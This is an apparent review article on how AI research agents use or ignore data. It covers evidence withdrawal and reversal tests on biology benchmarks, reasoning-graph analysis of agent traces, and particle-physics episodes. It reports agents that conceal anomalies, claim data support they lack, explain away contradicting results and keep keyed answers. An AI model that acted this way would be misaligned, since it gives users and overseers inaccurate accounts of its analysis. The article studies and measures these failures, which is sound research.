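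Reversal is a more demanding test because the data positively support another option. The Claude agents chose that option in 61% of runs, kept the original answer in 30%, and chose a third option or gave no answer in the rest.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on the original data but had the two lowest EGA scores, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, had the highest. With six agents, this inverse relationship between accuracy and EGA is not statistically significant. Part of Haiku's lead comes from runs in which it changed its answer after withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. Under the strict variant, all six agents score between 17% and 28%.

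### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow reversed evidence because it analyses the data badly, or because its prior knowledge outweighs what it finds. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li kept the evidence but prevented agents from applying prior knowledge to it. For ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with an arbitrary code such as G21386, in the data, the question, the options and the background text. They also deleted other labels that an agent could use to recover the names. The reference statistic selected the same option as it had before these changes on all ten questions.

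| Claude agents, ten gene questions (%) | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Follows reversal | 58 | 93 |
| Keeps credit for the key after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |

When the names were hidden, the agents scored roughly at chance without data. With data, they did almost as well as they had with the names visible, so they had been able to do the analysis. Hiding the names also made them follow the reversed evidence more often, in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The two GPT models changed in the same way, from 53% each to 93% and 87%. The models could still recognise one of the studies from its background text, but leaving out the question about that study made little difference.

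Withdrawal improved less because an agent can still answer by elimination when the gene names are hidden. It can check the three genes that remain in the data, find that none fits, and choose the code that is missing from the data.

The result supports the idea that prior knowledge competes with the data. Zhang and Li acknowledge that it doesn't show prior knowledge is the only cause, because hiding names also removes cues that help an agent interpret a dataset. One of their comparisons fits the idea poorly. Across single runs, agents followed the reversal slightly more often when they had answered the question correctly without data (62%) than when they had not (57%). If prior knowledge were all that mattered, the difference should go the other way. However, the gene-name test is better evidence because it holds the questions fixed, while this comparison mixes very different kinds of questions.

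The agents can rely little on memory in the synthetic genetics problems. In one, they estimate how much more strongly two stretches of DNA touch in patients than in controls. The reversed version swaps the patients with the controls, so the correct estimate keeps its size but changes sign. Across the four problems, 53% of the Claude agents' answers changed as the edit required, while repeated runs on unchanged data agreed 47% of the time. The agents therefore tracked the reversal about as well as their own inconsistency allowed. They had difficulty getting the numbers right. Claude Opus 5.5 met the benchmark's standard on 42% of original runs, Sonnet 5 on 17% and Haiku 4.5 on none.

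Li and Ho found a related weakness across all 129 of their problems, a "consistent gap between noticing and acting". Models noticed a diagnostic sign that something was wrong but failed to change the analysis. Li and Ho say stronger models do better mainly because they correct the problems they notice. On the single-cell questions, more capable models had no such advantage, perhaps because they also have more prior knowledge to fall back on.

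### Scores and judges that reward the wrong run

A benchmark that compares answers with a fixed key can't distinguish a derived answer from a remembered one. When the data were withdrawn, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit on the single-cell questions. When the data were reversed, an agent that ignored them kept full marks, while one that followed them got zero.

Zhang and Li measured this with the probability that a run that follows the reversal outscores one that does not, counting ties as half. The probability was 0.11 for the benchmark's score, whereas it should be close to 1 for a grader that rewards use of the data and would be 0.5 for one whose scores don't depend on it.

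That figure partly reflects the test's design, since the answer key stayed the same while the data changed. A judge that reads the analysis could in principle do better. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question, the key, a condensed trace and the final answer, without mentioning that anyone might have edited the data. It scored 0.12, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.10 in the same role. In one case, an agent had to say which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay, but the file no longer contained any cells from deep decay. Agents on all three scaffolds said those cells were missing and gave the answer in the key, VCAM1, based on the gene's known function. The benchmark gave each agent full credit, and the Opus judge gave each 7 out of 10.

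The judges improved when Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough and that unsupported answers must score low. On the same runs, the probability rose to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, and the scores for the three VCAM1 answers fell to 3 out of 10. Some ungrounded answers still earned credit after withdrawal. In their own reports, the agents claimed full support from the data in 84% of runs that followed the reversal, compared with 13% of runs that kept the key. A grader could use these claims, but the official score does not count them.

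On the synthetic problems, the grading hid correct responses to changed data. Li and Ho pass an answer only if every quantity falls within a set tolerance. On the DNA problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 from the original data and −1.87 from the reversed data, while the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Its estimate correctly changed sign when the data were reversed, but it scored zero both times. An agent that ignored the reversal and answered 1.87 both times would have received the same scores.

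### Forced choice

Multiple-choice questions with no option to decline may push an agent to choose the answer marked correct in the key. If one of the four genes must be right, an agent that finds PECAM1 missing from the data but rules out the other three can validly choose PECAM1 by elimination, but EGA gives no credit for that inference.

Zhang and Li tested whether the question format was to blame by adding a fifth option, that the data provided are insufficient, and running the Claude agents another 486 times. The agents never chose this option when they had the original data, but they chose it in 57% of runs after the evidence was withdrawn, and credit for matching the answer key fell from 77% to 31%. On a question about the gene TMPRSS2, Claude Sonnet 5 had originally given the keyed answer as "a low-confidence extrapolation" from other findings and prior knowledge, but it declined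 to answer once the extra option was available. So the question format accounts for much of the agents' failure when evidence was withdrawn, and the 77% overstates how readily an agent would assert an unsupported finding in its own report.

When the evidence is reversed, the data do support one of the options, so forced choice does not explain the agents' failures. The fifth option is wrong in these cases, and agents chose it in only 6% of runs. Credit for the original key fell from 30% to 21%.

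### Few questions

With only eighteen questions, the rate for each model is uncertain. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for how often Claude Opus 5.5 follows a reversal, and 30% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5. These ranges are too wide to rank the models, but they support the general finding that the models don't use the data consistently, since the highest upper limit for any of the five is 91%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the questions allow a second reasonable analysis, and without them the Claude agents follow 65% of reversals instead of 61%.

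The selection of questions is a bigger concern. Questions that one statistic can decide are often about famous genes, and the Claude agents answered 96% of the marker-gene questions without data. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, reports that GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench questions from the text alone. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 18 questions are probably easier to answer from memory than the other BAISBench questions. On less familiar material, agents would have less prior knowledge to weigh against the data. GPT-5 answered only 35% of HeurekaBench's own questions without data.

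Agents do better in experiments on other material. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 11 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex and asked for an answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). They compared 100 runs on the real data with 100 runs on data in which they shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns. Both sets of runs included changes that should not matter, such as generic column names or a prompt that suggested an answer.

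On average, the agent leaned towards yes on six datasets and towards no on the other five. For five of the six, its answers on real data barely overlapped with those on shuffled data, so it was responding to something in the data. For the sixth, the average was 56 and the overlap was larger, which leaves the positive answer in doubt. Shuffling amounts to withdrawing evidence. Rewolinski and colleagues did not reverse any evidence, so they could not detect an agent that keeps its answer when the data contradict it. They also found that the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

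*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests agents in simulated laboratories built from real laboratory records. An agent reads a laboratory's notes and preliminary conclusions, designs its own experiments and receives results that depend on the laboratory's true state. Wan and Zhu changed that state but not the notes. The agent's conclusion matched the new state in 8 of the 10 altered states that allowed a verdict. In another, it was right only about the direction of the effect.

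These tasks are hard to answer from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 could not recall the published conclusion for any of the 52 tasks in the benchmark, and neither of two models passed any task without running experiments. Wan and Zhu also modelled each new state on a documented case of the same kind of problem, so the altered results did not contradict textbook knowledge the way swapping PECAM1 and PAX7 does. Ten states is a small sample, but both this result and the gene-name test indicate that agents mostly follow the evidence when they have no strong expectation about the answer.

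### Reasonable distrust

An agent may be right to distrust data that contradict established biology. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests agents on altered physical laws, states that evidence overcomes a prior when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds the opposing log-prior odds. Suppose an agent gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and PAX7 does not, and that one file in 1,000 has these two columns swapped. If thousands of cells in a file show the opposite pattern, the probability of that pattern is still at least about 1 in 1,000 when PECAM1 is the true marker, because the columns may be swapped. The data can therefore favour PAX7 by a factor of about 1,000 at most, however many cells the file contains. The odds still favour PECAM1 by at least about 10 to 1, so the agent should conclude that the file is probably faulty.

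That conclusion would have been correct in Zhang and Li's experiment, because they had altered the files. The wording of some questions also makes the results harder to interpret. The PECAM1 question, for example, is about which gene researchers used, and editing the data doesn't change that. The gene-name test can't distinguish an agent that ignores data out of habit from one that distrusts them for good reasons. Both need to know which gene they are looking at, so both would follow the reversal if the names were hidden.

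Zhang and Li make two replies. First, most runs that kept the key never mentioned a conflict. An analyst who suspects a faulty file should tell the reader, and an answer that doesn't mention the suspicion conceals the anomaly. Second, the agents did only slightly better on reversals that look biologically ordinary. When the edit just shifted the proportions of cell types, which vary between samples anyway, the agents followed it in 67% of runs, and distrust of impossible biology can't explain the remaining third.

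The runs that did mention a conflict vary in quality. Claude Sonnet 5 had a file in which RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein of rod cells in the retina, was far more active in cone cells. It reported the contradictory values, concluded that the cell labels were right and that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and said that its answer came from known biology. This diagnosis was specific enough to check and essentially correct. Claude Opus 5.5, given a swap involving the gene HES1, found almost no HES1 activity in the relevant cells and chose it by ruling out the other options, "not because the data show it". It disclosed the basis of its answer but didn't explain the contrary measurement. Zhang and Li object that even the more careful agents doubt only the results that contradict the expected answer.

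No human analysts were tested on the edited files, so nobody knows what EGA a biologist would achieve. The molecular biologists studied by Fugelsang and colleagues also blamed the method for most contrary results at first, but then followed up more than two-thirds of them. The agents could not repeat an experiment, but they could have examined the file further. The Claude agents' median run lasted 38 seconds on the reversed data, eight seconds longer than on the original data.

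## How often agents revise a hypothesis during an investigation

Zhang and Li gave their agents a finished dataset and a fixed question. An agent that runs its own investigation has more opportunities to correct itself, because it can change its mind after a result and choose the next test accordingly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents do this. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, then analysed the reasoning in a sample of just over 600 traces.

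### The tasks and the agents

Four of the eight domains contain workflow tasks, in which the agent carries out a procedure whose steps are largely known, such as a simulation. Three are hypothesis-driven, so the agent has to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contains, by choosing tests and interpreting the results. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, counts as strategic reasoning. One domain uses a real microscope. In the ion task, software calculates each result from thermodynamic data, so an agent can mix reagents in unscripted ways.

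The study compared three base models: GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and an action, reads the result, and continues in the same stream of text. In tool calling, it issues structured commands through the provider's interface and need not explain them. Agents could call the model 20 to 40 times per task and carried nothing over between tasks.

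The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the easiest level of each domain, with ReAct before the slash and tool calling after it.

| Task | Kind | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out an unknown molecule's structure from its spectra | Hypothesis-driven | 42 / 25 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Identify the positive ions in a solution | Hypothesis-driven | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
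| Recover a hidden network of resistors from measurements | Hypothesis-driven | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Plan a synthesis from chemicals on sale | Strategic | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Operate an atomic force microscope and analyse the images | Workflow | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Simulate atoms to predict a material's properties | Workflow | 53 / 80 | 7 / 13 | 7 / 60 |
| Build a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface | Workflow | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
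| Train a model to predict the formation energies of materials | Workflow | 73 / 100 | 73 / 53 | 0 / 80 |

Agents generally did better on workflow tasks, and GPT-4o solved almost none of the hypothesis-driven ones. There were exceptions, though. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a larger share of the circuit tasks than of the simulation tasks, and every agent failed every attempt at the third of the four microscope levels.

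### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues converted traces into graphs of the reasoning to see how agents reached their answers, which a success rate doesn't show. They used only ReAct traces, because those contain written thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in two passes.

In the first pass it read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps:

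- Hypothesis: a claim or best guess that the agent could still revise.
- Test: an action that seeks new scientific information, such as a measurement or a lookup.
- Evidence: whatever a tool returned.
- Judgment: an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the output.
- Commitment: an answer that the agent has settled on without full support and will not revise. The labelling model could infer this from the agent's actions.

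Final answers had their own label. In the second pass, the model drew arrows between the steps. An arrow could mean that a test addressed a hypothesis or produced evidence, or that evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis. An update was an arrow from an earlier hypothesis to its revised version. The model had to quote the trace for every label and arrow.

Software then searches each graph for set patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test is an untested claim. Evidence with no arrow to later reasoning is unused. The study's term for an update from one hypothesis to another, prompted by evidence, is "refutation-driven belief revision". A trace with no updates is a "fixed belief trace".

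In one example of unused evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested every known structure with a certain molecular formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It wrote that it would focus on the candidates with a particular chemical group, but then simulated a series of structures it had invented instead.

### A mismatch that the agent saw and overruled

Another trace shows an agent explaining an anomaly away. The task was to identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), in which the molecule's hydrogen atoms produce signals. A signal's position depends on the atoms' surroundings, its size depends on how many hydrogens produce it, and the number of peaks it splits into depends on how many hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms.

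Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an ester with an isopropyl group, which is a carbon atom carrying one hydrogen and two methyl groups, and asked a tool to simulate the molecule's spectrum. The simulation had a double peak at 1.46 parts per million from six hydrogens, three in each methyl group. The measured spectrum had a double peak nearby, at 1.43, but from only three hydrogens. The agent recorded the difference and correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."

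In its final message, the agent wrote that "simulations are approximations and can have errors", listed features of the spectrum that it thought fitted, and submitted the isopropyl ester. In the graph, an arrow marked "contradicts" runs from the agent's judgment to its hypothesis, and no update follows.

The agent's excuse does not explain the mismatch. A simulation can easily misplace a signal by a few hundredths of a unit, but the number of hydrogens in an isopropyl group is fixed and does not have to be estimated. The agent also cited the four-peak signal in the measured spectrum as support, but that signal counts against its answer. Four peaks normally indicate three neighbouring hydrogens, and so a single methyl group, whereas the lone hydrogen of an isopropyl group has six neighbouring hydrogens. The agent could have tested a rival structure by using the same simulation tool on a molecule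 with one methyl group in that position.

### The rates

Across all the graphs, agents gathered evidence and left it unused in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. In 71% they never updated a hypothesis, and in 26% they revised one after a refutation. They put the same hypothesis to several independent tests in 7%. The models differ a good deal, as these percentages from the study's appendix show:

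| Pattern, % of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered and not used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis updated | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left without repair | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| A judgment leads to a new test | 47 | 62 | 16 |

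The text of the same appendix gives different figures from the table, with revision after refutation at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, and a judgment leading to a new test in at most 1% of traces. Only the table's figures agree with the overall rates. Those in the text may be left over from an earlier round of labelling.

Ríos-García and colleagues found much the same mix of patterns in workflow and hypothesis-driven tasks, and at every level of difficulty. They conclude that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the problem. But failing to revise a belief is a less serious fault in a workflow task, where the first plan may be right.

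### What a share of traces can tell us

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, and an agent whose first guess is correct has nothing to revise. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents keep three out of four refuted hypotheses, although Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (2026) quotes one of the study's senior researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, as saying that despite clear contrary evidence the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

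The more relevant rate is how often these agents revised a hypothesis after acknowledging a contradiction, and the table suggests it was roughly half the time or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% of traces contain a revision after refutation, and 23% contain a contradiction without repair. If no trace contains both, a revision occurs in 41 of every 64 traces that contain either, or 64%. Any overlap would make the share higher. The same calculation gives a minimum of 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B.

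The estimate covers only contradictions the agent acknowledged. The labelling model had instructions to extract what the text states without correcting it, so a contradiction the agent never mentioned would rarely appear in the graph. If the study caught such cases at all, it would count them as unused evidence.

The 71% and 26% figures are nearly the same finding, because almost every trace either contains a revision after refutation or contains no revision. The two rates add up to 97% overall and to between 95% and 99% for each model.

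The 68% for unused evidence also needs care, because a trace counts if even one result goes unused. If an agent receives ten results and has a 10% chance of leaving each one unused, the probability that it leaves at least one unused is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An agent that collects more evidence will score worse on this measure even if it is equally careful with each piece. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate, and why GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest. Some of the unused evidence is also unimportant, because the labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, including routine messages such as a list of files.

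### How far to trust the labels

Three domain experts checked the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the labelling model on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.067 between the experts. It was low because they accepted almost every label, which makes chance agreement very likely, and because they rarely rejected the same ones. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for such lopsided ratings, which was 0.853.

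These figures suggest that the labels and arrows in the graphs are mostly right. They are less informative about missing arrows, because the experts rated items that the model had produced. The study's main findings concern evidence with no arrow leading from it and hypotheses with no update, so an arrow the model failed to draw can make sound reasoning look faulty. The model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, which made such omissions more likely.

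In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mistook a directory for a file while setting up a simulation of silicon. Ríos-García and colleagues present the trace as a case of fixed belief, with six hypotheses and no update. But the label on a later test shows that the agent ran the simulation with a file inside that directory. It seems to have corrected the mistake without stating a new hypothesis, and a graph built from written statements can't record a correction made only in action. The criticism may still apply to the agent's other hypothesis, that it had heated the silicon too fast.

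An agent might also say it has revised its hypothesis without having done so. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati tells Science News that a model can write correct intermediate steps and then give a wrong answer, or write wrong steps and then give a correct answer. The written reasoning may therefore not reflect what determined the answer.

A second set of labels, made by people, avoids some of these problems. Domain experts marked notable steps in 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, in both scaffolds. They marked 176 places where an agent recognised a dead end and changed its approach, and about eight times as many (1,465) where it repeated tool calls without taking in anything new. This supports the claim that these agents often persist when they should change course. The agents did check their work often, since the experts marked 1,433 attempts to validate a result and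 only 276 places where a needed validation was missing. Only one expert labelled each trace, so the consistency of these counts is unknown.

### Base model or scaffold

If agents revise their hypotheses too seldom, a better scaffold may not be enough to fix the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures, based partly on a statistical analysis of which tasks the agents solved.

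They first gave each base model multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning, and estimated two abilities, K and R, from the answers. They then fitted the probability of success, p, with

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·K + c·R + s + v + g + t.

Here s is the effect of the scaffold, v is the effect of how detailed the tool descriptions are, g is the effect of scoring a whole task or only part of one, and t is the effect of the individual task. The intercept a and the slopes b and c can differ for each of 16 combinations of domain and difficulty level. Reasoning ability alone accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the base model's reasoning ability and knowledge together account for 45.2%. Domain and difficulty account for 32.5%, individual tasks for 20.7%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

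The formula has one scaffold effect for all models, so opposite effects in different models partly cancel, and the success rates show that this happened. On average across the eight domains at their easiest level, GPT-OSS-120B solved 7% of tasks with ReAct and 51% with tool calling. GPT-4o did slightly better with ReAct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with tool calling. None of the eight versions of the formula that the researchers compared lets the scaffold effect vary by model.

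Much of the trouble with GPT-OSS-120B was formatting, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as missing closing tags. This also affects the graphs, which all come from ReAct traces. ReAct was the scaffold that suited GPT-OSS-120B least, and the model's rates there pull down the overall revision rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's revision rate is 41%.

The share attributed to reasoning ability can also include the effects of other differences among the models. For each combination of domain and difficulty, the formula fits an intercept and two slopes to only three models, so it can reproduce almost any differences among them, whether or not reasoning caused them. The analysis supports the conclusion that these models differed greatly in how many tasks they solved, and that the choice between these two scaffolds mattered much less on average.

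The two scaffolds also do not represent all scaffolds. Both keep a running history and have no planner, critic or separate record of beliefs. If the history grows too long, they shorten earlier tool outputs to 100 characters, which removes evidence from the agent's view. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the scores show only what minimal scaffolds achieve, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaffolds cannot fix the problem. LamaLab's *Corral*, the software behind the study, also includes scaffolds for planning and self-evaluation, but the experiments did not use them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which tests a protocol that makes an agent record its beliefs, reports that agents explicitly revised their beliefs under the protocol but not with planning alone.

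### Starting from part of an earlier run

The other evidence against scaffolds comes from an experiment in which agents inherited part of an earlier run. The researchers ran each task 15 times and selected tasks that an agent solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. They then started new runs with steps from an old one already in the history, as if the agent had taken them itself. The software reran the old tool calls so that the results matched the current state of the task. Some agents inherited the first one or two steps of a successful or failed run, and others inherited all but the last one or two.

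One or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate above the baseline in workflow tasks, but only a nearly complete successful run helped in hypothesis-driven tasks and synthesis planning. Even with early successful steps, agents had less than a 5% chance of solving a given hypothesis-driven task in every one of four to six attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues take this to mean that good examples of reasoning do not repair the base model's habits. A simpler explanation for the curve is that inheriting the first steps of an NMR task doesn't help, because they usually request spectra the agent would have requested anyway, while the last steps often contain the answer. The experiment also measured success, and an agent could solve more tasks without reasoning any better, or reason better and still fail.

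The study's best evidence that agents hold on to a wrong hypothesis comes from the failed runs, because it doesn't depend on the labels in the graphs or on how many contradictions a trace contains. In the spectroscopy and ion tasks, agents that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time, even though the experiment included only tasks they could solve from scratch at least 20% of the time. In the machine-learning workflow, they still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Mistaken reasoning in the history evidently made it harder to reach the right answer.

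### People and newer models

Ríos-García and colleagues contrast their agents with human scientists but have no human baseline, which would mean giving chemists the same tools and turning their notes into graphs. This would be feasible for at least one domain, since the ion task follows a procedure taught in introductory chemistry. People would probably leave some results unused too, and they might not state every change of mind. Bisht and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents do not reliably question their own hypotheses, but add that people don't do so spontaneously either and acquire the habit through years of training.

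The three models are also old by late 2026 standards, and no one seems to have rerun the study with newer ones or published a critique of it. Science News reported that agents built on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, had yet to be tested. The study did include one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, but its formatting errors make it a poor representative. The newer agents that Zhang and Li tested often noticed missing evidence and gave the expected answer anyway, so the habit has not disappeared, though its current rate in open-ended investigations is unknown.

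Models seem to adjust their confidence in the right direction when given evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models short descriptions of individual findings, for example that a related drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene, and measured how much each finding changed their belief in a stated hypothesis. On average, every model became more confident after supporting findings and less confident after refuting ones, and inconclusive findings had little effect. The size of these changes varied widely between models. The researchers supplied the hypothesis and asked for the update, but an agent in the middle of an investigation has to keep track of what it believes and recognize without prompting that a result calls for a change.

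## Conclusions defended against the agent's own data

An agent that never revises a hypothesis may reach a correct answer but explain it wrongly, and its own output files may contain the measurements that show the error. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and looks for it in 28 runs, or episodes, in which coding agents worked on a particle physics problem. A wrong explanation does harm even when the answer is right, because researchers rely on the explanation to predict where the answer will stop holding.

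### Muons, electrons and early light

The agents used a simulation built with Geant4, software that models how particles pass through matter. In the simulation, a 40 GeV muon or electron travels through glacial ice and passes 10 to 25 metres from a single light detector. The particle gives off Cherenkov light, which charged particles produce when they move faster than light does in the ice. The simulation records when each photon reaches the detector and which process produced it. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times alone can distinguish muons from electrons.

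A muon leaves a long, straight track and emits light at a fixed angle of about 42 degrees, so only a short stretch of the track sends light directly to the detector. Photons from that stretch arrive first and close together. Later photons have scattered in the ice or come from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron sets off a cascade of secondary particles within a few metres, whose light arrives over roughly 10 nanoseconds (ns).

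A good way to tell them apart is therefore the fraction of early light:

f(W) = (photons arriving less than W ns after the first) / (all photons in the event).

With W = 1, one set of runs at 10 metres averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per event, and the two averages are almost the same.

The obvious alternative is the standard deviation of the arrival times. At 10 metres, this spread happens to be about the same for a muon, whose long track produces a narrow peak and a few late photons, as for an electron, whose compact cascade produces a broader pulse. At 20 and 25 metres, fewer photons arrive, the late ones affect the spread more, and the muon's spread is larger by about 2 to 4 ns. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the average muon spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, while the fraction of early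 light hardly changed. So most of the muon's spread comes from a few late photons, not from the length of the track.

### Four prompts

Claude Opus 4.6 ran five episodes with each of four prompts. An agent could run the simulator at most six times, enough to cover both particles at three distances, with 50 events per run.

- Open-ended: the agent gets the research question and the simulator, and chooses the distances. The prompt also warns that a real detector resolves only about ten light pulses per event.
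- Scaffolded: the agent gets the same question, fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 metres, and five compulsory steps. In one of them it must write a section titled "What could be wrong".
- Answer supplied: the prompt defines the fraction of early light and explains the physics. The agent tests this measure and compares it with the overall spread.
- Misleading background: the prompt claims that muons should have the larger spread, which is true at 20 and 25 metres, and that electrons should have more early light, which is false. The agent computes both measures, names the best one and explains the physics behind it.

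Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt.

An episode counts as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's method reproduces the claimed result at the distances the agent presented as evidence, but its explanation either conflicts with its own simulated events or is one the agent claims holds generally with support from only one or two distances. An episode in which the agent offers no explanation can't fall into this category.

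| Prompt | Wrong mechanism, Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong mechanism, Gemini 2.5 | Main measures the Opus agents chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Asymmetry of the arrival times (2), number of photons (2), median time (1) |
| Scaffolded | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 | Number of photons (3), a statistical classifier (1), early light within 20 ns (1) |
| Answer supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Early light within 0.5 to 1 ns (5) |
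| Misleading background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | Early light within 1 ns (1), spread or time span of the first ten photons (2), overall spread (1), number of photons (1) |

The full paper's count for the Gemini models is three of eight, while the abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives four. The full paper is more reliable because it describes each episode. It also discusses a fourth case, which probably explains the difference. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that its measure separated the particles almost completely at 10 metres, but in its own data the measure did little better than chance. Because the answer was also wrong, Eulig classes the episode as a detectable failure.

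None of the five open-ended agents found a timing measure that worked at every distance with enough photons. All five agents that received the measure reproduced it correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres. The Opus agents could therefore carry out the analysis but didn't discover it on their own.

The scaffold helped the Opus agents less than their count of zero wrong mechanisms suggests. All five computed a fraction of early light, but four tried only windows of 5 ns or longer, which dilute the muon's early peak. They saw little separation and dropped the measure. Two agents correctly described the late light from knocked-on electrons, which implies that a narrow window should work best, but neither used one. Four of the five ended with a measure they didn't explain, so by definition they couldn't have a wrong mechanism. Both Gemini models offered explanations under the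 same scaffold, and their own data contradicted both explanations.

### Episode 19

In episode 19, an Opus agent received the misleading background. It computed the fraction of early light within 1 ns and got 0.365 for muons and 0.170 for electrons at 10 metres, 0.365 and 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 and 0.338 at 25 metres. The agent correctly rejected the background's claim that electrons have more early light than muons.

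The agent then chose the overall spread as the best measure. It argued that muon photons have an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 ns because they come from a range of positions along the track. But in its own table, the muon spread at 10 metres was 6.73 ns, barely above the electron's 6.52 ns. If the agent's geometric explanation were right, the particles should differ most at this distance, the closest of the three. The agent also rejected the fraction of early light, claiming that it wasn't consistently higher for the same particle. But muons had the larger fraction at all three distances in the figures the agent had just used to refute the background.

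All five Opus agents and both Gemini models given this background rejected the false claim. Two of the seven, the agent in episode 19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then defended the overall spread with physical explanations that their own data contradict. So an agent may check a claim supplied by someone else and still fail to check its own in the same run.

The prompt may account for some of this difference. It told agents to compute the fraction of early light for both particles at each distance, so the numbers that refute the false claim were bound to appear side by side, but it didn't tell them to compare their final explanation with the data. The explanation in episode 19 also came partly from the background, which had already attributed the muon's larger spread to the range of distances that the photons travel. The agent added the figure of 10 to 15 ns and the claim that the spread was a robust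 measure.

The Gemini episodes with the scaffold are cleaner evidence on this point because the scaffold prompt supplied no physics to repeat. Flash argued that electrons should have the larger spread at all distances. In its data they did at 10 metres (5.68 ns against 4.73 for muons), but muons had the larger spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10) and 25 metres (8.84 against 6.61). Pro argued that geometry gives muons the larger spread, and proposed classifying events at 10 metres as muons if their spread exceeded 3.79 ns. In its own data, electrons had the larger spread at that distance (5.98 ns against 4.27), so the rule preferentially selected electrons.

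### An anomaly noticed and anomalies never computed

When given the misleading background, Flash explained away a result that contradicted its argument. It had argued that a muon's long track spreads out the arrival times, and its results agreed at 10 and 20 metres. At 25 metres, the spread was larger for electrons (8.89 ns) than for muons (8.04 ns). Flash reported the reversal but still called the spread "a robust indicator". It attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" without testing that explanation.

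The reversal was probably due to chance, because muons again had the larger spread at 25 metres when Eulig pooled the runs. Flash was therefore right about muons, but it defended that conclusion by citing a cause it hadn't tested. It had used all six of its simulations on two particles at three distances, so it couldn't have repeated the measurement, but it could have reported the reversal as unexplained.

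The three Opus agents in the open-ended condition made a different mistake. Each computed the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's own time range, so longer events had longer windows. At 10 metres this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that the electron's compact cascade produces a sharper burst of early light.

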